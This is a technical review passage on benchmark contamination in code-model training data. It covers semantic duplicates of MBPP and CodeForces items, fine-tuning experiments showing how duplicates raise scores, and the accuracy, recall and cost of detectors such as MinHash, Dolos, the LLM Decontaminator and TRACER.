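For MBPP, a pair counted as a match if both texts described the same task, or if the training task was harder and solving it would trivially solve the test task. The instructions for CodeForces were looser, and in the final check a pair counted if the training problem gave significant insight into a major part of the test problem.

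An earlier version of *soft contamination* reports that the researchers checked the labels against 190 pairs they had annotated by hand. On MBPP, Gemini recognized about 96% of the pairs they had marked as the same task in different words. It also accepted 4.5% of the unrelated pairs as the same task.

Even an error rate of 4.5% matters here, because each item had at least 100 candidates. If every unrelated pair had a 4.5% chance of passing, an item with no semantic duplicates would have a 99% chance of appearing to have one. The rate is very uncertain, because it comes from only 20 unrelated pairs, and a stronger model rechecked the pairs that Gemini had flagged. Also reassuringly, 90% of MBPP items have a duplicate even if only the closest match counts. Nearly all MBPP items probably have semantic duplicates in the data, but the figure of exactly 100% is less certain.

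For CodeForces, the share is 28% when counting only the closest match, and it rises as the search includes more matches. Gemini also missed about 30% of the pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem. By the paper's definition, the true share is therefore probably higher than 76%, especially because the search covered so little of the base model's data. Easier problems were more likely to have a duplicate.

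### What text matching removed

Spiesberger and colleagues then ran text-based methods on the pairs they had confirmed. MinHash with a cut-off of 0.8, combined with a 13-gram containment check, removed 0.00% of the MBPP pairs and 0.09% of the CodeForces pairs. MinHash combined with clone detection removed 0.21% of the MBPP pairs. All the methods together removed 0.57% of the MBPP pairs and 10.87% of the CodeForces pairs.

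Spiesberger and colleagues found their pairs by meaning, so most of the pairs share little wording. When they had a language model classify 1,200 of the MBPP pairs, only 2.2% were near-verbatim, so a method that caught every near-verbatim copy and nothing else would have removed about 2% of the pairs. The 0.00% therefore doesn't measure MinHash's recall on edited copies. An auditor would measure that by planting altered test items.

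The sphere function is typical. This is the MBPP solution, without the line that imports Python's `math` module:

```python
def volume_sphere(r):
    volume = (4/3) * math.pi * r * r * r
    return volume
```

And this is the training item that Gemini matched with it:

```c
double VolSphere(double x){
  return (4/3) * M_PI * pow(x, 3);
}
```

With the tokenizer from the hand calculation, the two functions share no three-token shingles, so their Jaccard similarity J is 0. Even as sets of single tokens, they share only 3 of 14 tokens, so no sensible MinHash setting would flag this pair.

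(The training function is also wrong. In C, dividing the whole number 4 by 3 gives 1, so the function returns three-quarters of the right volume. A semantic duplicate can set the right task and still teach the wrong answer.)

The CodeForces result looks worse for MinHash. Of the 1,150 confirmed pairs, about 176 (15.3%) were near-verbatim, while 0.09% is a single pair. But these 176 aren't a fair sample of near-verbatim copies, because the paper defines the category as text that is nearly word-for-word but different enough for standard deduplication to miss. Olmo 3's developers had also searched their data for shared n-grams before releasing it, which would have removed many of the closest copies of any benchmark the search covered.

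Length may also have contributed, because many of the training items are a problem followed by a long worked answer, which lowers J just as surrounding code does.

### Fine-tuning on duplicates

To see whether semantic duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on material from half of MBPP, then tested it on both halves. One run used exact copies of the items, and another used semantic duplicates by Claude Opus 4.5, which reworded each problem five times and wrote five different solutions that passed the tests. They also tried training texts that had a high cosine similarity to MBPP items but weren't duplicates.

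Before fine-tuning, the model solved 46.4% of the MBPP problems and 55.3% of HumanEval. These are the scores afterwards, with the change in percentage points:

| Fine-tuning data | MBPP, seen half | MBPP, unseen half | HumanEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact copies | 63.0% (+16.6) | 48.8% (+2.4) | 49.2% (−6.1) |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1% (+8.7) | 53.6% (+7.2) | 67.0% (+11.7) |
| Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 48.8% (+2.4) | 53.1% (−2.2) |

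Exact copies helped mainly with the items the model had trained on, as one would expect from memorization. Semantic duplicates helped about as much with unseen items as with seen ones, and even more with HumanEval.

The numbers are noisy. Each score has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the gain of 7.2 on unseen items is only about 1.5 standard errors if the two scores are independent. The HumanEval gain is a little over two. (Both models attempted the same problems, so a paired comparison would be somewhat more sensitive.)

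The comparison with exact copies also changes more than the wording. Claude's solutions used varied approaches and had a comment above nearly every line, so they may have been better training data. *soft contamination* similarly suggests that the unexpected HumanEval gain arose because the semantic duplicates were varied enough that the model had to generalize.

Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalization" for gains that extend to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. MBPP doesn't fit this pattern, since HumanEval scores rose too. Their clearest example is MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries in which the model must pick the killer from two suspects. Fine-tuning on exact copies of half the mysteries raised accuracy from 66.0% to 87.9% on that half and 87.3% on the other. Fine-tuning on semantic duplicates, which told new stories based on the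 same clues, worked almost exactly as well. Accuracy on True Detective, another set of mysteries, stayed at around 28%. This is only weak evidence that the skill didn't transfer, because Olmo 3 does little better than chance on True Detective, which may be too hard for it to show any improvement.

Training on duplicates of test items doesn't always raise accuracy. On ZebraLogic's logic puzzles, exact copies raised accuracy on the unseen half from 36.9% to 43.4%, but paraphrases left it almost unchanged. Duplicates with shuffled clues, new categories and new wording lowered it to 28.4%.

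### Realistic amounts

A model trained only on duplicates is exposed to far more of them than it would be in an ordinary corpus, so Spiesberger and colleagues estimated how often they occur naturally. In their sample from the 0.1% of texts closest to an MBPP item, 40% were semantic duplicates of that item, which implies about 4 duplicates of any one item in every 10,000 training texts.

They then mixed duplicates of MuSR items into ordinary fine-tuning data at that rate. With 125 items and four duplicates each, this meant replacing 500 of 10,000 examples. They fine-tuned three models and measured accuracy on the other 125 items after ten passes through the data:

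| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates raised scores on unseen items by 10 to 11 points in all three models. For Olmo 3, there was no difference after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the score of the model trained without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

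The rate is realistic for MBPP, but Spiesberger and colleagues applied it to MuSR, for which they had found no semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data. Beginners' exercises like those in MBPP are far more common than long murder mysteries with a fixed logical structure like those in MuSR. The experiment therefore shows the effect duplicates of MuSR would have if they were as common as duplicates of MBPP.

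This leaves an awkward gap in the evidence. The clearest case of narrow gains comes from a benchmark with no natural duplicates. On MBPP, which has duplicates all over the training data, the model also got better at HumanEval, and that looks more like learning to program. (The two benchmarks are similar, though, so a gain on both could still be fairly narrow.)

### Leaks or ordinary practice?

Some researchers judge semantic duplicates by their effect on scores. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of Code Llama on reworded HumanEval items. Its score rose from 36.0% to 81.1%, well above GPT-4's 67.0% at the time. A search for shared runs of ten tokens found none of the reworded items. They conclude that such items are contamination and that developers should remove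 them. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) also counts as contamination any material close enough in meaning to point the model to the right answer, such as discussions and fragments of solutions.

Useful practice also raises test scores, so a training item's effect on scores is not enough to show that it leaks a test item. Training on one set of MuSR mysteries improved accuracy on different mysteries by about 21 points, and few people would say that one mystery leaks the answer to another. Yang and colleagues found a GSM8K test question about a family's ages that differs from a GSM8K training question only in its names and numbers. GSM8K's training questions are meant to be trained on, so it would be odd to call them leaks. But a model that learns the pattern from them may do well on the test without being much good at mathematics. Yang and colleagues leave open whether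 such a question counts as a leak.

The opposing view is that many semantic duplicates are common exercises and learning from them is ordinary learning. For example, Yang and colleagues count an exercise to sum the numbers from 1 to n as a rephrased HumanEval problem, though anyone could think of it without having seen HumanEval. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) points out that the number of short, self-contained, interview-style problems is limited, so a large synthetic dataset may cover most of them. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that duplicates can arise when people independently invent similar problems.

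Coincidental matches are especially likely in code because one idiom can serve many purposes. In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) matched an MBPP function that checks whether all the numbers in a list are different with a training function called `is_simple`, which checks a graph. Both compare a collection's length before and after removing repeats. The code is the same apart from names and return values, but `is_simple` solves a different problem.

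### Where the two views part

Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model sort their pairs into seven forms, roughly from the closest to the most distant. The examples in this table are made up, and use the MBPP task of checking whether all the numbers in a list are different:

| Form | Example of a training item | CodeForces | MBPP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near-verbatim | The same request with a word or two changed | 15.3% | 2.2% |
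| Paraphrase in the same language | "Return True if the list has no repeats" | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Another programming language | The same function in Java | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Another human language | The same request in Chinese | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Logical complement | "Return True if any number occurs twice" | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general task | "List every number that occurs more than once" | 8.0% | 22.6% |
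| Same algorithm, different problem | "Check that no two students have the same ID" | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Under both views, a restatement of a long problem is a leak. In one Codeforces problem, the task is to write a program that helps a character called Tina reduce a square grid by a factor of k. A problem in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data has the same character, grid and numerical limits in slightly different sentences. Two people would not come up with all of that independently, so the problem is a leak even under the definition used here, which requires a copy.

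A leaked problem can come with an incorrect solution. Another Codeforces problem describes a game in which Alice tries to eat as many cakes as possible and Bob tries to stop her. The training data contains a close restatement of it, but the attached program picks the best outcome for Alice on Bob's turns as well as hers, as if Bob were helping her.

As with short pieces of code, a near-verbatim match on a short problem proves little, and most MBPP problems are short.

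The views disagree completely about shared algorithms. One MBPP item asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Gemini matched it with a training item that asks for the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the MBPP problem into the training problem, which has a well-known solution, Kadane's algorithm. Someone who judges by effect will say that the training data gave away the hard part, while someone who considers this ordinary learning will say that a model that knows Kadane's algorithm and sees that it applies here has solved the problem fairly, since programmers learn standard algorithms in order to use them this way.

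Complements, more general tasks and shared algorithms make up about 70% of the pairs for MBPP and 73% for CodeForces, so the headline figures depend heavily on whether these count as duplicates. Excluding them would leave about 310 CodeForces pairs, so at most two-thirds of the 468 problems could have a duplicate. The real share would probably be much lower, because some problems have several. The paper's figures don't show how many MBPP items would still have a duplicate.

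A training item may derive from a test item even if the wording differs. Developers now use language models to write much of their training data, and a model that has seen a benchmark may reproduce its problems in new words. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* warns that synthetic data can hide leakage in this way. It also reports that popular synthetic datasets resemble HumanEval and MBPP more than they resemble LBPP, a newer and harder test. Leakage would explain this resemblance, but so would the small number of distinct easy problems.

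### Fair comparisons without settling the dispute

Part of the disagreement comes from using one word for two problems. An auditor who wants to know whether test items got into a corpus has good reason to leave out common exercises, since nobody copied them. Someone who wants to know how well a model handles unfamiliar tasks should consider these exercises wherever they came from. If the training data covers every MBPP task many times over, a high MBPP score is good evidence that the model can do beginners' exercises, but weak evidence of how it handles less familiar tasks.

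Some AI developers would reply that this is intentional, because they want the training data to cover every common task. Spiesberger and colleagues call the objection valid, but think these developers should say openly that their scores don't measure performance on unfamiliar problems. They also recommend reporting results on a second benchmark from the same field, since a gain on only one of the two suggests shallow generalization.

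In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) offer a way to compare models without deciding what counts as a leak. They distinguish training on test data, which they consider wrong, from training on the kind of task a test contains, which they consider acceptable or at least unavoidable. Training on the task still makes comparisons unfair if some models have had much more of it. Among 56 base models, those trained after November 2023 beat older models trained with the same amount of computing power by about 7 points on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and 19 points on GSM8K.

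Their remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same task data before comparing them. After they did this with all 56 models, the gap between older and newer models was no longer statistically significant. They didn't test this on MBPP or HumanEval, but it should work for beginners' programming exercises, which are easy to find in large numbers. It wouldn't correct for a model that had memorized particular test items.

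*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) screens its own training data only for direct reuse and close paraphrase of test items. It compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, using exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and an assessment of meaning. The comparison covers whole task descriptions but not reference answers. There are about 5 million pairs, few enough to compare every one, whereas Spiesberger and colleagues had to use an embedding search to narrow down 350 million texts.

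## Detectors that compare structure or meaning

Edit distance, syntax trees, embeddings and language models can find copies that MinHash misses, but each comparison takes much more computing. Detectors that use them usually start with a faster method that selects likely pairs, so any copy missed in that first step goes undetected.

### Edit distance and syntax trees

Riddell and colleagues searched for HumanEval and MBPP solutions in the GitHub part of the Pile and in 60 GB of Python files from The Stack. For each solution, they slid a window of the same length through every file, one character at a time, and scored each passage by its edit distance from the solution, with 100 meaning identical. Code elsewhere in the file does not affect this score.

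For each benchmark item, they kept the 500 closest passages and scored them again with Dolos, a plagiarism detector for programming courses. Dolos converts both programs to syntax trees and compares short runs of nodes, so renaming variables makes no difference. The final score is the higher of the original score and the Dolos score.

Edit distance and Dolos fail on different copies. One match in The Stack is an MBPP solution with almost every line commented out. It scores 91 by edit distance but 0 in Dolos, which ignores comments. Dolos checks a renamed copy only if its edit-distance score is in the top 500.

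Searches like this are slow. Riddell and colleagues estimated that searching just the Python files of The Stack for MBPP items would take 520,000 CPU-hours, or about 59 years on one processor. Comparing precomputed MinHash signatures for the same items and files would take seconds.

They counted an item as seen if its best match scored 100:

| Benchmark | Items | Seen in the Pile | Seen in The Stack |
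| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | 164 | 20 (12.2%) | 31 (18.9%) |
| MBPP (test part) | 500 | 18 (3.6%) | 104 (20.8%) |

BigCode trained StarCoderBase on the Stack files, then trained it further to make StarCoder. In their MinHash audit of StarCoder's data, Zhou and colleagues confirmed only three leaked items from HumanEval and four from MBPP.

Part of the difference must come from copies that whole-file MinHash can't find, but part comes from false matches. For example, Dolos gives a score of 100 when it compares an MBPP solution that counts the numbers `>= 0` in a list with a function from The Stack that counts those `<= 0`.

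The 20 HumanEval matches in the Pile can't be copies of the benchmark, because the Pile dates from 2020 and HumanEval from 2021. The matching code was either written independently or comes from an older source that both share. Sixteen of the 20 items also have a perfect match in The Stack, so about half of the 31 matches there may not be copies of the benchmark either.

The share of HumanEval with a match in The Stack also depends heavily on the cut-off. It rises to 39.6% when the cut-off drops from 100 to 90, and to 63.4% at 80.

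### Accuracy on matched problems

StarCoderBase-15.5B solved 72% of the tenth of MBPP problems with the closest matches (36 of 50) and 22% of the tenth with the most distant ones (11 of 50). As in Zhou and colleagues' audit, the matched problems might just be easier, but here a second model's results provide a check. CodeGen-NL-16B, which trained on the Pile, solved 11.5% of the 104 problems with a perfect match in The Stack and about 22% of the others. StarCoderBase-15.5B solved 71% of the 104 and 34% of the others. The 104 problems were harder than the others for CodeGen-NL but much easier for StarCoderBase, so StarCoderBase had probably learned from the matching code.

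The same check doesn't work for HumanEval. CodeGen-NL-16B solved 60% of the 20 items with a perfect match in the Pile and 8% of the others, although the Pile can't contain copies of HumanEval. So a gap this large can arise without leakage. Functions that many programmers have written are likely to have a match, and they also tend to be easy.

Riddell and colleagues then rescored each model without the items matched in its own training data. The models' ranking stayed the same, but the comparison covered only three model families. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* reports that rankings change between contaminated and uncontaminated test sets. Different test sets can also rank models differently for reasons unrelated to leakage, so neither result settles whether leakage changes rankings.

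### A language model as the judge

The LLM Decontaminator, which Yang and colleagues released in 2023, can detect a rephrased test item even when the code looks different. For each test item, it retrieves the k training items with the most similar embeddings and prompts a language model such as GPT-4 to judge whether each one is a rephrased version. With k = 1, checking HumanEval takes only 164 queries to the language model, however large the corpus is, but the search misses a duplicate ranked second. The auditor also has to embed the whole corpus first.

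To test it, Yang and colleagues reworded HumanEval items in Python and translated them into C and JavaScript. Each test mixed 100 rewritten pairs with 100 random ones. These are the F1 scores:

| Method | Unchanged | Reworded Python | C | JavaScript |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared run of ten tokens | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better of two embedding models | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| LLM Decontaminator | 1 | 0.995 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

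The zeros don't mean much, because the rewriting procedure tries again whenever an n-gram search detects its output. The high scores are slightly inflated, since random pairs of programming problems are easy to tell apart.

On real data, the tool flagged 26 HumanEval items (15.9%) in a 2.4 GB sample of StarCoder's training data. It also flagged 21 (12.8%) in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 tasks that an OpenAI model wrote. One match from another corpus is a recursive function that converts a number to a different base, while the HumanEval solution uses a loop. Base conversion is a standard exercise, so this match is weak evidence of copying.

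Estimates for MBPP vary even more. Dai, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *MHPP*, ran a separate leakage detector on the test split and got a contamination rate of 65.4%. They also found many of the problems on GeeksforGeeks, a tutorial site, and noted that MBPP's problem writers could consult the internet. Zhou and colleagues' figure is 0.4%, while Spiesberger and colleagues found a semantic duplicate of every test item. These studies searched different material and counted different things, so a contamination rate is hard to interpret without knowing which detector produced it.

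### TRACER

Di, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *TRACER*, describe a detector that compares task descriptions instead of code. It has four stages:

1. A language model rewrites every description in a short, plain style.
2. An embedding model scores each pair. Pairs at 0.9 or above count as identical, and those at 0.6 or below as unrelated.
3. A language model reads the remaining pairs and labels each one.
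4. A language model looks for trivial tasks, and the program discards any pair that contains one.

The labels are "functionally identical" (one solution works for both tasks), "nearly identical" (the same problem with different constraints or formats), "shared logic" (different problems with the same algorithm), and "unrelated".

For example, one HumanEval item requires checking whether every opening bracket in a string has a matching closing bracket. A training task from Magicoder's dataset describes the same problem in a long paragraph, and TRACER labels the two as functionally identical. Even after the first stage, their descriptions share 5 of 32 distinct words and no run of two words, so their Jaccard similarity J is 0 with two-word shingles.

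Di and colleagues tested TRACER on 540 pairs that they had labelled by hand, drawn from three benchmarks and three sets of training tasks. Of these, 29 were functionally identical, 108 nearly identical, 128 had shared logic and 275 were unrelated. To compare TRACER with older methods, they counted the first three groups as contamination:

| Method | F1 | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
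| TRACER | 0.92 | 91% | 93% |
| Program similarity, adapted from Riddell and colleagues | 0.65 | 57% | 76% |
| Word matching | 0.57 | 58% | 57% |
| LLM Decontaminator | 0.29 | 17% | 100% |

(TRACER and the LLM Decontaminator both used GPT-5.)

Almost half of the pairs count as contaminated, so a detector that flagged every pair would have an F1 of 0.66. Word matching and program similarity scored no higher.

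The LLM Decontaminator's recall is low partly because it looks only for rephrased versions of the same task. A perfect detector of identical and nearly identical pairs would find 137 of the 265 contaminated pairs, for a recall of 52% and an F1 of 0.68. But the LLM Decontaminator's recall of 17% means it found only about 45 pairs, so it missed at least two-thirds of those 137. Di and colleagues' test pairs were much harder than those in Yang and colleagues' test, because Di and colleagues chose only pairs with an embedding similarity above 0.5.

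This selection also favours TRACER, which uses the same embedding model for its second stage. If that model gives a pair of duplicate tasks a low score, the pair can't appear in the test, so TRACER's recall on all duplicates is probably below 91%.

Di and colleagues didn't test MinHash. It would probably have scored very low, because few of the pairs are likely to share much wording. If it had found every functionally identical pair and nothing else, its F1 would have been 0.20.

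The full TRACER pipeline had an F1 of 0.91 when it had to assign all four labels. Removing only the rewriting stage lowered this to 0.72, and removing only the filter for trivial tasks lowered it to 0.74. With embeddings alone, F1 was 0.37.

The embedding stage hardly affects accuracy, but it reduced the number of pairs sent to GPT-5 from 171,654 to 13,489, and the cost from about $1,636 to $129. Even the larger set includes only pairs with a similarity above 0.5. At the same rate of about one cent per pair, comparing HumanEval with all 75,000 tasks in Magicoder's dataset would involve 12.3 million pairs and cost roughly $117,000.

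The filter for trivial tasks removed 19% of the pairs that TRACER would otherwise have reported. It discards tasks that a single built-in function can do, such as finding the largest number in a list, which is the example Di and colleagues use to illustrate "functionally identical". Discarding such tasks is reasonable if the aim is to find training tasks that give a model an unfair advantage. But if someone copied a whole benchmark into the training data, TRACER would leave out its easiest items, even where the copies were exact.

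TRACER reads only descriptions, so it also can't find a solution that someone posted without the problem statement. It is therefore better suited to collections of training tasks than to files from GitHub.

### One near-duplicate and 156 rows set aside

Some matches remain uncertain even after a person has read them. Shibaev, Biktimirov and colleagues (2026) found this in *ReMaRL* when they checked about 10,000 problems from KodCode, a set of programming problems with tests, against their benchmarks. They wanted to use the problems to train a small network that controls the order in which a language model fills in its answer.

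They found one near-duplicate that they were confident about. A HumanEval item and a KodCode problem both require a function that returns the words in a string that have a given number of consonants. In both, the function is called `select_words` and the examples include `select_words('Mary had a little lamb', 4)`, which can hardly be a coincidence. The solutions differ, so a search for the HumanEval solution could easily miss this leak, but a search for the example would find it.

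Shibaev and colleagues removed that problem and set aside 156 rows in total, including uncertain matches and common beginner exercises. They warn against treating all 156 as confirmed leaks. Leaving them all out removes less than 2% of the subset, but a report on leakage would need to count the confirmed match and the uncertain ones separately, because the number of leaked problems could be anywhere from 1 to 156.

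KodCode's developers had already flagged 94 questions in their full collection, but the near-duplicate was still in the subset. Shibaev and colleagues also looked at the public code of other projects that train on this data. In two of them, they found no step that removes benchmark items, but they couldn't tell which rows those projects had used.

### MinHash as the first pass

*Robust Learning of Diverse Code Edits* (2025) describes an audit that stopped after MinHash. The researchers compared their code-editing data, much of it synthetic, with four benchmarks using MinHash and LSH. They found no matches and concluded that the training set contained no benchmark data. MinHash can't support that conclusion, especially for synthetic data, which may restate benchmark items in new words. (The paper attributes the procedure to StarCoder and StarCoder2, but BigCode used MinHash only to deduplicate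 those models' data.)

A more careful auditor might run MinHash first and then send the matches to a stronger detector. This takes little compute, but the stronger detector can only reject false matches. In Zhou and colleagues' audit, people checked the matches. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the same two-stage arrangement for deduplication, but for decontamination, Beam's developers chose their containment check after measuring the precision and recall of different settings.

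This table gives the chance that LSH passes different copies on to the second stage. One setting is the 17 bands of 15 values from UltraData-Code, and the other is the high-recall alternative of 63 bands of four:

| Copy | J | 17 × 15 | 63 × 4 | What could still find it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three scattered tokens replaced | 0.74 | 17% | over 99.99% | Edit distance |
| A variable renamed in ten places | 0.33 | practically 0 | 54% | Syntax trees |
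| `mean` translated into Ruby | 0.13 | practically 0 | 2% | A language model |
| Unchanged, in a file ten times as long | 0.10 | practically 0 | 0.6% | Containment or a sliding window |
| Same task, new wording and new code | 0 | 0 | 0 | Embeddings and a language model |

(The first two rows assume an original with 100 five-token shingles. The Ruby row uses three-token shingles.)

Any similarity check after LSH would remove more of these. With a cut-off of 0.7, only the first row could survive.

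Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, measured how much a text-based first pass can miss, though on mathematics problems, not code. The audit covered 1.67 million training items and 1,949 test items. Two reviewers labelled 594 candidate pairs without seeing any similarity scores. The first two columns of figures come from pairs that Xin had kept separate from those used to choose cut-offs, and the last covers the whole collection:

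| Rule for removing an item | Leaks found | Precision | Items removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match | 7% | 100% | 82 |
| Exact match, n-grams or MinHash | 30% | 70% | 1,021 |
| The same, or embedding similarity of at least 0.95 | 63% | 82% | 1,491 |
| The same, or embedding similarity of at least 0.80 | 99% | 16% | 16,067 |
| Mainly a language model's judgment | 98% | 98% | 1,314 |

The language model could have found at most 30% of the leaks if it had been given only the text matches. Xin avoided this limit by running the text and embedding searches separately and combining their candidates. Each rule's true recall is probably lower than its figure in the table, because the labelled pairs couldn't include a leak that every search missed.

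Embedding similarity alone can't replace the judge. Xin checked 59 items that the 0.80 rule would remove and found that 52 were different problems, such as ones that used the same template with different numbers.

A high cut-off can miss leaked items. *ExecVerify* (2026) reports checking synthetic coding problems with a cut-off of 0.95, following KodCode's method. The researchers read the few closest pairs, found that they were different problems, and called the data effectively free of contamination. In Xin's test, a 0.95 cut-off missed 37% of the leaks, and 61% of those in the pairs used to choose cut-offs. The two studies may have used different embedding models, so Xin's rates won't apply exactly to *ExecVerify*, but reading only the closest pairs can't show how many duplicates scored lower.

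MinHash can still save work without losing leaks if the auditor uses it to settle test items instead of to discard files. Once someone has confirmed a copy of an item, that item has leaked and needs no further search. Every other item goes on to the next stage, which searches the whole corpus again:

1. MinHash compares each item with whole files and single functions, and a person confirms the matches.
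2. An n-gram search measures how much of each remaining item occurs in each file, which finds unchanged copies in long files.
3. An embedding search retrieves the 100 closest functions or task descriptions for each item that is still unsettled.
4. A language model labels these pairs, and a person reads the ones it flags.

For all 164 HumanEval items, the fourth stage would involve 16,400 pairs and cost about $156 at TRACER's rate. Embedding the corpus would cost far more, which is probably why Spiesberger and colleagues embedded only 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data.

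The first stage saves more work on some benchmarks than on others. Zhou and colleagues' search found copies of all 40 QuixBugs items, so an auditor could have stopped there. It found copies of only three HumanEval items, which would leave 161 for the slower methods. An auditor can learn which later searches are worth running by planting altered copies of test items in the corpus beforehand and counting how many each stage finds.
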